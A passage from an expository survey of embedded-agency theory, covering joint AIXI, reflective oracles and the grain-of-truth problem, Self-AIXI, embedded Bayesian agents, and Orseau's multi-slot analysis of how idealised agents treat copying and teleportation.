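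If the right bit has a forecast of 0.6, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.399, normalising raises the forecast for the right bit to 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalising always works in the long run for bits that follow a computable rule, even if the remaining bits follow no rule. Joint AIXI's problem with the echo is therefore that it keeps reserving probability for the end of its history, though nothing in its world threatens it, rather than that it comes to expect the wrong percept.

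The proof concerns the programs that print the history so far and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, anyone running such a program can recognise the first violation, so the violation in effect marks the end of a finite string. As a string grows, the programs that print it and mark its end carry less and less weight compared with all the programs whose output begins with it. The probability of a violation therefore tends to zero relative to the probability that the rule holds.

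Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI with a normalised distribution learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions are taken, provided that the percepts never stop. The theorem gives no rate of learning. It also covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent takes, while planning requires predictions for the actions it rejects. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the result fails for stochastic environments but leave the question open. Kusum has since proved a stochastic version for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle.

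The negative result rules out a general guarantee that holds for every sequence of actions, as AIXI's does. Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave if it ran. Its own policy would choose its actions, and might never produce a sequence on which it fails. It could learn well in ordinary environments without normalising, but nobody has shown whether it does.

Another design in the same paper keeps the universes as hypotheses but lets only percepts change their weights. For every sequence of actions, it gives the percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does, up to a constant factor, so it does learn the echo. But it loses the attraction of joint AIXI, which was that the agent's own actions also changed the weights.

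### An agent written on the world's own tape

Joint AIXI generates actions and percepts by the same rules, but something outside the universe still computes its decisions. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove this outside computation in stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, while an unlimited computer outside it still runs the code. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. In their final model, the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

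The world can then be a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other. Let $\pi_t$ be everything in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, code and memory together. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$, of at most $\tilde l$ bits, with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

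Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The equation has no actions or percepts. The only choice in it is the starting program, and the programmers who choose it are also part of the world.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A programmer with 10,000 bits could fill a square of 100 by 100 cells. One small pattern in the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as it survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, much like the anvil. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may need to learn about gliders and dodge them. A copy of the agent is also easy to represent here, as another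 square with the same contents, subject to the same rules.

This model avoids both of AIXI's obstacles, because the agent is an ordinary part of the world and the world computes it. It also makes general guarantees harder to obtain. A world that can read the agent's code can give that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent does as well as all others in every world.

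Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with "so few assumptions" is a useful theory of intelligence. This is a strong objection for anyone who wants to design an agent, because the equation ranks starting programs without describing how a good one would work. The ranking also depends on $\rho$, about which Orseau and Ring admit they know very little. They also say their framework sidesteps the problem of self-reference. It picks whichever program does best, and that program deals with self-reference only as far as this helps it do well. The best program in the Game of Life might have a detailed model of itself, or it might just have a reflex that moves its heart out of the way.

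## Building agents whose hypotheses include themselves

AIXI weighs hypotheses and plans with the mixture. A less drastic way to embed it than Orseau and Ring's is to keep this method and look for a set of hypotheses that contains the agent using it. Adding the agent to an existing set isn't enough, because the larger set changes what the agent does, so the added hypothesis may no longer describe it.

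### The circularity

In Matching Pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they play many rounds, and agent 1 believes that agent 2 either always shows heads or always shows tails. Agent 1's best policy is then to copy agent 2's previous coin. Agent 2 started with equally simple hypotheses, none of which describes a copier, so its designer adds one that does. Once agent 2 is convinced that it faces a copier, it alternates between heads and tails and wins every round. Agent 1 has no hypothesis in which agent 2 alternates. If its designer adds one, agent 1's best policy changes, and agent 2 again lacks a hypothesis that describes agent 1.

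Meulemans and colleagues identify this circular dependency as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class of policies that contains the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that class.

Some fixed points are easy to find but too small to be useful. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. If every player is certain from the start that the others will follow a particular equilibrium, their beliefs are correct but they have nothing to learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also discusses a richer example, in which two agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, and responds to any defection by defecting from then on.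 Suppose agent 1 is certain that agent 2 will start defecting in round 10. With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1 does best to cooperate for eight rounds and start defecting in round 9, and that policy is also in the class. But the class covers only this game, which both agents must know in advance.

The class of all possible policies is too large. It is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive weight.

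### What a grain of truth guarantees

Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the agent's history, and let $\xi$ be the agent's mixture. If $\mu$ is in the mixture with prior weight $w(\mu)$, then for every history $h$

$$\xi(h) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(h).$$

If the true process has a weight of 1/1000 in the mixture, the mixture always assigns the history at least 1/1000 of the probability that the true process does, however long the history becomes. This limits the agent's total prediction error, and its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities.

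In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this fact to repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. Each player plans optimally given its beliefs, which assign positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. The players don't have to assume the others are rational.

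The theorem applies to copies as it does to any other players, because each player believes the others' policies are independent of its own. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even between copies. In the repeated game, the theorem is compatible with permanent defection, which is always an equilibrium, and with permanent cooperation backed by the threat of permanent defection, which is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

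Finding an interesting class that met the theorem's condition was harder. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved results suggesting that this was difficult or impossible. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, the first non-trivial class took 22 years to appear.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, since each has to simulate the other simulating it. Giving both an oracle for whether ordinary programs halt doesn't solve this, because a machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another machine with the same oracle.

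*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about machines that themselves use the oracle. Each question asks whether a machine $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

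Letting the oracle answer randomly in the borderline case prevents contradictions. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were above 1/2, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, and the oracle would always have to answer no. If $x$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Only $x = 1/2$ is consistent, because the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer randomly. For the same reason, the program that defeated AIXI's mixture by always printing the less probable bit no longer causes a contradiction.

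A reflective oracle has to satisfy these rules for every machine at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one exists, using a fixed-point argument that gives no method for building one.

An agent with this oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. It describes a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether that probability is greater than 1/2. A yes means that action 1 is at least as good as action 0, and a no means the reverse. The calculation of $u$ may involve other agents of the same kind, because the agent never has to run them.

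In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose action 1 is cooperation and the payoffs are divided by 5 to fit the scale. If the copy cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $0.6q$ and defecting has an expected payoff of $0.2 + 0.8q$. So $E$ outputs 1 with probability $0.4 - 0.1q$, which is below 1/2 for every $q$. The oracle therefore always answers no, and both copies defect. The agent's model of the world contains its own program and the copy's, so the agent has full knowledge of its position. It defects because Fallenstein and colleagues gave it causal decision theory, which holds the copy's action fixed.

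In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers replace the coin a player would toss. A player's two actions are equally good only if the other player shows heads half the time, and the only consistent oracle makes both players do that. Agents that use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

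### How the ideal agent becomes a member of its own class

In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended this work from single choices to agents that act over many steps, which gave a reflective version of AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then proved that the best policy for the resulting mixture can be computed with the oracle the mixture uses.

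The class consists of every probabilistic program that can query the oracle. Some of these programs run forever without producing an output, so their output probabilities would sum to less than 1, but the oracle's answers assign the missing probability. An agent can estimate any program's forecast by asking the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions locate the probability to within about 0.001.

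The mixture must also be in the class. A program can average the members' forecasts because it can estimate each one by this method without running any member.

The remaining task is planning, which is the step that fails for AIXI. AIXI's hypothesis class usually includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This class contains AIXI's mixture but not its policy. An agent with a reflective oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but no finite precision can show that two values are exactly equal, so a program that refines its estimates until one action proves better might run forever. The agent can instead settle the comparison with one query to the oracle, and if the values are equal, it doesn't matter which action the oracle selects.

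The ideal agent is therefore itself a program that queries the oracle. If several such agents play a computable game, the environment each one faces is also in the class, so each has a grain of truth about the others.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own paper does so by constructing a class that contains all computable policies and the best policies for every reasonable prior over the class, and by proving that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium.

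In an unknown game, a Bayesian player may decide that exploring is too dangerous and never find out that it was wrong. The 2016 and 2025 papers therefore use Thompson sampling instead, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that such an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

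The older impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's result assumes that for every randomising policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class takes only actions to which the randomising one gives a reasonable probability. The oracle class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that at step $t$ determines what the $t$-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program disagrees with it somewhere. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff, so exact ties never occur. Players in Matching Pennies then stop randomising and can no longer both be rational and predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't include arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs, and that the oracle can arrange exact ties. This is correct, but it makes the randomising depend on ties that real payoffs would seldom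 produce.

### What "limit computable" means

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by starting with "no", running the other program, and switching to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right and stays right, but an observer who still sees "no" after a year can't be sure that it's final.

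For reflective AIXI, this means there is a program that can be stopped at any time and whose output improves as it runs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no comparable result is known for AIXI, unless one accepts a policy that is only approximately optimal. So an agent that can represent itself is easier to approximate than one that can't. But the result gives no rate of improvement and doesn't establish how well the program would do with a realistic amount of computing.

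All the agents must also use the same oracle. Two valid oracles can give different answers to borderline questions, so agents with different oracles might fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The assumption is most natural when an agent predicts only itself.

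### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and it has to search exhaustively to find out what those actions are. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies that it might be following. After each action, it raises the weight of the policies that made the action likely. It chooses

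$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ forecasts. The agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. It then learns from the improved action, so its next forecast of itself is better.

Suppose a job takes two days. Working today gives a reward of −6, and working tomorrow as well gives a reward of 10. AIXI assumes that it will finish, so it values starting the job at 4 (ignoring the discount). Self-AIXI begins with two equally weighted hypotheses about itself, a diligent policy that works on 90% of days and a lazy one that works on 10%. Working today would be evidence for the diligent policy, raising its weight to 0.9 and the chance of working tomorrow to 0.82, so Self-AIXI values starting at 2.2. It starts, and tomorrow it will finish, because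 finishing then gives 10 and stopping gives nothing. With a richer set of policies, Self-AIXI would learn from such episodes that it finishes what it starts, and its estimate would approach AIXI's.

The example depends on the agent treating today's action as evidence about tomorrow's. Wyeth and colleagues found that one formula in the original paper leaves this update out. Under that formula, the chance of working tomorrow would stay at 0.5, so starting would be worth −1 and the agent would turn the job down. They think the omission was probably unintended, and describe the agent the formula defines as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

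Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. This brings back the circularity, since adding the policy changes $\zeta$, which changes the policy. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. independently showed that a reflective oracle provides a class of policies that satisfies this assumption.

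The other assumption, "sensible off-policy", is that the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent forecasts for its own behaviour is not much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds apart from some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for simplicity priors. For any fixed number of steps the agent plans ahead, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which it never converges to the best policy. This can happen even when the agent has a grain of truth.

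The two-day job suggests how such a failure can arise, although it is much simpler than the construction in the proof. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.1 on being diligent. Working today would raise that to 0.5, which gives an even chance of working tomorrow and a value of −1, so the agent stays idle. After one idle day, its weight on being diligent falls to about 0.01. Its forecast of idleness comes true every day. A grain of truth makes the agent's beliefs about itself accurate, but accurate beliefs can be self-fulfilling and keep it from a better policy. Planning two steps ahead would fix this example, but a longer job would cause the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid it by letting the number of planning steps grow without limit.

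### One mixture over universes

Self-AIXI learns about itself and about its environment separately. Its actions change only the weights on policies, and its percepts change only the weights on environments. The embedded Bayesian agent that Meulemans and colleagues propose has a single mixture $\rho$ over universes $\lambda$, as joint AIXI does, and both actions and percepts change the weights:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}, a_t)\,\frac{\lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}{\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}.$$

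The forecast $\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ is the agent's self-model, and $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ is its model of the environment. In the earlier example with two universes, considering cooperation raised the estimated chance that another machine would cooperate from 0.6 to 0.75. An embedded Bayesian agent makes the same inference. Self-AIXI would keep the estimate at 0.6, because it treats its own action as no evidence about anything outside itself.

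The mixture has to give every possible action some probability, because an agent that is certain it will never defect cannot predict what would follow if it did. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

Unusually, what the agent has to learn in this design depends on its own prior. Changing an ordinary agent's prior doesn't change its environment. But an embedded agent's true universe includes its policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior changes the universe it has to learn about. If the agent's hypothesis class contains that universe, both the self-model and the environment model converge to the true probabilities.

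Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways of choosing actions. The full planner uses only the environment model and assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Like AIXI, it would therefore plan as though it could still choose well after an anvil had crushed its processor. The other planner looks a few steps ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. It could in principle predict that a crushed processor would lead to bad actions, if it had learned how damage affects its actions.

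### The Reflective Universal Inductor

Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that fix this for embedded agents. One adapts reflective oracles, and the other, the Reflective Universal Inductor, uses a new kind of oracle that answers questions only about the forecasts of a particular mixture of programs. The mixture includes all programs that can query this same oracle, subject to a limit on their use of it. Like a reflective oracle, the new oracle can answer at random in borderline cases, and Meulemans and colleagues proved that it exists.

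| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the probability that machine $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$? | Is the mixture's probability for the next bit greater than $p$? |
| Programs that may never answer | The missing probability goes to the possible outputs | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different priors | All agents share one prior |
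| Questions per action | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
| Planning | Infinite horizon | A finite number of steps, which may grow over time |

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and this choice doesn't depend on how simple the program is. The Reflective Universal Inductor counts only the 0.5 and the 0.1, which keeps it closer to the simplicity prior that AIXI uses. It is also closer to current practice, because an agent built on a language model uses one learned predictor and doesn't query an oracle about arbitrary programs. The shared prior is a restriction for agents from different designers, but not for copies, which already have the same prior.

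### Asking which programs the world runs

In all these designs, a hypothesis is a process that generates the agent's history. In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, a hypothesis instead describes the state of the physical world together with the outputs of programs. A formal rule determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The agent knows its own source code, so it can use the rule to check whether the world runs that code. A reflective oracle would help the agent predict what a program outputs, whereas this rule is for determining whether anything in the world computes that output.

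The agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its code follows the policy wherever the world runs that code. A copy needs no separate treatment because it is one more place where the world runs the same code. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because the agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. One strange consequence is that the agent can't prefer that a program not run, other things being equal, so it couldn't object to a simulation of suffering merely because the simulation exists. Wyeth and Hutter class the theory as a more extreme departure from AIXI and leave it outside their comparison.

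### Containing oneself without finding oneself

Every agent in this section has unlimited computation or, at best, runs a program that approaches the ideal at an unknown rate. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. An agent with unlimited computation has no use for a faster version of itself, but for a real machine, whether its code could run faster is one of the most important facts about that code.

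The convergence theorems concern only forecasts, so they also guarantee limited self-knowledge. Two universes that give the same forecasts keep their relative weights forever. One may contain a program that weighs hypotheses and makes plans, while the other contains a quite different program that always produces the same actions. The agent can then predict its actions perfectly without ever learning which program produces them.

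An agent may also be unable to tell which position it occupies in the world. A universe generates one agent's stream of actions and percepts. A designer can construct such a universe from a world with several agents by keeping only what agent 1 does and sees. If agent 2 runs the same deterministic program and has the same history, keeping agent 2's stream instead gives the same sequence. As long as the histories match, the hypotheses "I am agent 1" and "I am agent 2" make identical predictions, and no amount of computation will let the agent tell which is true.

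## Working out which copy one is, and whose rewards to count

Two instances of one program with the same history can't tell which of them they are, but the best action for each may depend on it. Suppose one runs on a machine that its owner will switch off tonight, and the other on a machine that will run for years. Each must decide whether to start a job that brings a reward next week. To choose well, an agent needs a probability for each position it might occupy, and assigning these probabilities is the problem of self-location. The agent also needs a rule for whose rewards to count, because copying can give one agent several futures.

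Orseau (2014) modelled both problems in *The Multi-slot Framework* and used the model in a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, to work out when an ideal agent would agree to move or copy itself to another machine.

### Agents in slots

A slot is a place that holds and runs one agent, such as a computer or a robot body. At the start there is a single agent, in slot 1. Each time step then has three stages:

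1. Every agent outputs an action.
2. The environment decides, for each occupied slot, which slots will receive a copy of its contents, and makes all the copies at once.
3. The environment sends an observation, which includes a reward, to every slot that is now occupied.

An agent stays in slot 4 only if the environment copies slot 4 to itself. If the environment copies slot 4 to slots 4 and 9, there are two agents. If it copies slot 4 only to slot 9, the agent has moved, and if it doesn't copy slot 4 anywhere, the agent is gone. The agents can't see their slot numbers, the copying or one another's actions. Each has only the history of actions and observations along its own line of descent.

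An agent with history $h_{<t}$ that knows the environment $\nu$ can still estimate where it is. The probability that it is in slot $i$ is

$$P^i_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{\nu(h^i_{<t} = h_{<t})}{\sum_j \nu(h^j_{<t} = h_{<t})}.$$

The numerator is the probability that slot $i$ holds an agent with exactly this history, and the denominator is the sum of that probability over all slots.

Suppose the environment always copies the agent from slot 1 into slots 1 and 2 and shows both instances a green light. Each slot holds an instance with this history with probability 1, so each instance assigns probability 1/2 to being in slot 1. If the instance in slot 1 then sees a red light and the one in slot 2 sees a blue light, their histories differ, and each knows which slot it is in.

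Now suppose the environment tosses a coin, makes the second copy only on tails, and shows a green light in every case. Slot 1 holds the history with probability 1 and slot 2 with probability 1/2. The denominator is 1.5, the expected number of agents with this history. An agent that sees the green light therefore gives 2/3 to slot 1 and 1/3 to slot 2. By the same count, two thirds of the expected agents are in the tails world.

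### Three ways to count future rewards

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one stream of future rewards, so it is clear which rewards are its own. If the agent can be copied, its own rewards can be defined in many ways. Orseau's list of possible definitions includes the rewards in slot 1, those of the worst-off copy, those of every agent with the same history, whether related or not, and those in the slot whose number is the $t$-th prime. The papers analyse three less exotic definitions.

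The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies. In an environment $\mu$ that it knows, it values action $a$ at

$$V^{\text{copy}}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_i P^i(h_{<t}) \sum_j P^{ij}(h_{<t},a) \sum_{o} \mu(i \to j,\, o \mid h_{<t}, a)\,\bigl[r(o) + \gamma V^{\text{copy}}(h_{<t}ao)\bigr].$$

The first sum runs over the slots the agent might be in now. The second runs over the slots that might receive a copy, and $P^{ij}$ is the weight on the copy in slot $j$. The third averages over what that copy might observe. The notation $i \to j$ means the environment copies slot $i$ to slot $j$. In a deterministic environment that makes $n$ copies, each copy has weight $1/n$.

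Without the weights, the sum may be infinite. Suppose the environment doubles the number of agents at every step and gives each agent a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total at step $k$ is $2^k \times 0.9^k = 1.8^k$, which grows without limit. A policy that earned each agent a reward of 2 would also have an infinite value, so the agent could not tell that it was better. With equal weights, the first policy has a value of 10 and the second a value of 20 (these values omit the factor $1-\gamma$ that the report's first formula included).

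Orseau calls the choice of equal weights arbitrary, and it gives odd results because the agent divides the weight each time it is copied, rather than among all the copies that exist at the end. If two copies see different things and the environment later turns one of them into ten, those ten together still get only half the weight.

The fixed-slot agent counts only the rewards in one slot, chosen in advance:

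$$V^{\text{fixed},i}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{o} \mu(i \to i,\, o \mid h_{<t}, a)\,\bigl[r(o) + \gamma V^{\text{fixed},i}(h_{<t}ao)\bigr].$$

The slot is like a bank account whose balance the agent and all its copies want to increase, whatever happens to other accounts. The formula also assumes that the agent has been in that slot from the beginning, so it leaves out any future in which the agent moves away and comes back.

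The current-slot agent estimates which slot it is in and counts only that slot's future rewards, weighting the slots by $P^i$ if it is unsure. Its copies therefore have different interests once they learn that they are in different slots.

### Knowledge that a successor will lack

A planner has to predict its own later choices correctly, and copying makes that harder because it can destroy information. An agent may know that it is in slot 1 now and that, after copying, neither instance will be able to tell whether it is in slot 1 or slot 2.

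A current-slot agent that knows it is in slot 1 might have to choose whether to let the environment copy it. If it refuses, it receives a reward of 5 at the next step. If it agrees, it receives nothing until the copies act. The environment would then put copies in slots 1 and 2 and show them the same thing, and each copy would choose between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 6 in slot 1 and nothing in slot 2, while the right lever gives 4 in either slot.

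The agent would prefer its successor in slot 1 to pull the left lever, but that successor will assign 1/2 to each slot, value the left lever at 3 and the right at 4, and pull the right one. The agent should therefore value copying at 4 (ignoring the discount) and refuse. If it planned with its present knowledge, it would expect 6, agree to the copying, and end up with 4.

Orseau builds this requirement, called time consistency, into all three definitions. For the current-slot agent, the value of slot 1 depends on what the agent in slot 1 will actually do, given what that agent will know. The copy-centred agent likewise has to estimate its slot again at every step from the history alone, even if it worked it out one step earlier.

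### Teleportation by cut and paste

In the first teleportation experiment, the agent chooses at each step between staying in its slot for a reward of $R'$ and moving to the next slot for a reward of $R$. To move the agent, the environment copies it into the next slot and deletes the original at the same time, so there is only ever one agent. These are thought experiments with proofs, and the agents know the environment unless otherwise noted below.

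The copy-centred agent moves when $R$ is larger than $R'$ and stays when $R$ is smaller. Its single successor has weight 1 in either case, and the choices available later are the same in every slot.

The current-slot agent stays whenever $R'$ is above zero. It stays even if staying gives a reward of 0.01 and moving gives a reward of 1, because its old slot would be empty after the move and would yield no further reward. The fixed-slot agent does the same if its slot is slot 1, where it starts.

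Plain AIXI has no concept of a slot, but its history moves with it, so its behaviour is well defined. Orseau proved that for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a history after which AIXI moves if $R$ exceeds $R'$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and stays if $R'$ exceeds $R$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Experience rules out more and more of the environments in which moving or staying would yield some other reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no such environment can give a total discounted reward above 10. Once their combined weight is a thousandth of the weight on the hypothesis that moving yields $R$ and staying yields $R'$, they can shift the comparison by at most 0.01.

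The copy-centred agent and AIXI make the same choice for different reasons. The copy-centred agent predicts that it will be in another slot and counts that successor's reward as its own. In AIXI's hypotheses, it has only pressed a button that gives a reward of $R$.

### Copying first and deleting the original later

The second experiment changes the timing. If the agent stays, it receives $R'$ as before. If it copies itself, one instance appears in the next slot with a reward of $R$, and another remains in the old slot with a reward of 0. The old slot's instance acts once more, but this has no effect, and the environment then deletes it.

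Let $V$ be the value of always copying to a copy-centred agent. The two instances have a weight of 1/2 each. One gets nothing and has no future, while the other gets $R$ and faces the same choice again:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}.$$

Never copying is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore copies itself if and only if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

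With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step for staying, never copying is worth 10 and always copying is worth $R/1.1$, where $R$ is the reward per step for copying. The agent therefore copies only if $R$ is above 11. At a reward of 5, copying is worth about 4.5, so the agent refuses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to 101. In the cut-and-paste experiment, any reward above 1 was enough.

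The copy-centred agent demands so much because the equation for $V$ would be the same if a cut-and-paste machine destroyed the agent half the time. The agent therefore treats the certain survival of one copy out of two as a 50% chance of death. A patient agent loses more by dying, so it demands more.

Anyone who thinks that an agent survives as long as one of its copies does will find this threshold absurd. It results from the equal weights, which Orseau introduced to keep the sums finite. If the surviving copy had a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the threshold would fall from 11 to about 2.1. This experiment never has more than two agents, so its sums would be finite even without weights. An agent that added up its copies' rewards unweighted would copy itself whenever $R$ exceeded $R'$. The result is best read as showing how much the weights matter, since the framework gives no reason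 to prefer one set of weights over another.

The current-slot agent again refuses at any price if staying pays anything. Its old slot would receive 0 and then be empty.

AIXI again follows the higher reward after enough suitable experience. If copying gives a reward of 2 and staying gives 1, it copies itself at every step, and each instance left behind receives 0 and is deleted. The survivor has no memory of this, since its history contains a reward of 2 for every button press. Orseau calls this a kind of "anthropic effect" because the agent that makes the next decision is always one that survived the earlier copying, so it never expects deletion. The robot with the anvil also failed to plan for its own end, but it could have learned from harmless tampering, whereas here the only instances with relevant experience are deleted one step later.

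### Agents that have to learn about the copying

These results for the copy-centred and slot-centred agents assume that the agents know the environment. Orseau also considers learning versions that start with a mixture of all computable environments, as AIXI does, except that these environments have slots. The learning versions probably behave much like AIXI, because they observe no evidence that a second copy ever existed. For every multi-slot environment that fits the history, another without any copying fits it equally well.

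Orseau makes the task easier for the agents by telling them that they are in some version of the copy-then-delete experiment, leaving only the slot numbers unknown. The copy-centred learner then makes the same choices as its fully informed counterpart, because slot numbers don't affect its values.

The fixed-slot learner behaves much more strangely. It counts only those hypotheses under which it has always been in slot 1. Suppose copying and staying earn the same reward, and engineers force the agent to copy itself a thousand times before letting it choose. The agent that gets to choose is now in slot 1,001. But it no longer counts the hypotheses under which copying moved it, and under those that remain, pressing "copy" kept it in slot 1. Under some of these, pressing "stay" would move it elsewhere. The agent therefore treats continuing to copy as safe and stopping as risky.

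Orseau proved that if this agent is forced to behave one way for long enough, it continues to behave that way forever. If the engineers had forced it to stay instead, it would have stayed forever. The informed version of the agent would never have pressed "copy". A rule that ties an agent's interests to a location is therefore of little use if the agent can't observe its location.

### The cost of saying where one is

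The framework also allows a very short hypothesis that no observation can refute. Under this hypothesis, the environment copies each agent into two slots at every step and shows a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other. After 30 steps there are about a billion agents, one for each possible sequence of 30 bits, so any sequence an agent has observed fits the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is useless for prediction, because one of the agent's successors will observe 0 next and the other will observe 1.

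Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, had already proposed a remedy for such theories. A complete theory has to say where the observer is as well as what the world is like. It consists of a program $q$ that generates the world and a program $s$ that extracts one observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything observed so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest

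$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

In the doubling environment, $q$ is tiny, but $s$ needs about 30 bits to pick out an agent with a particular 30-bit history, so the theory is no shorter than a list of the observations. In a more sensible large world, $s$ is short compared with such a list. Hutter estimates that singling out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes 75 bits, the Earth among the planets 3 bits, and one person among 7 billion 33 bits.

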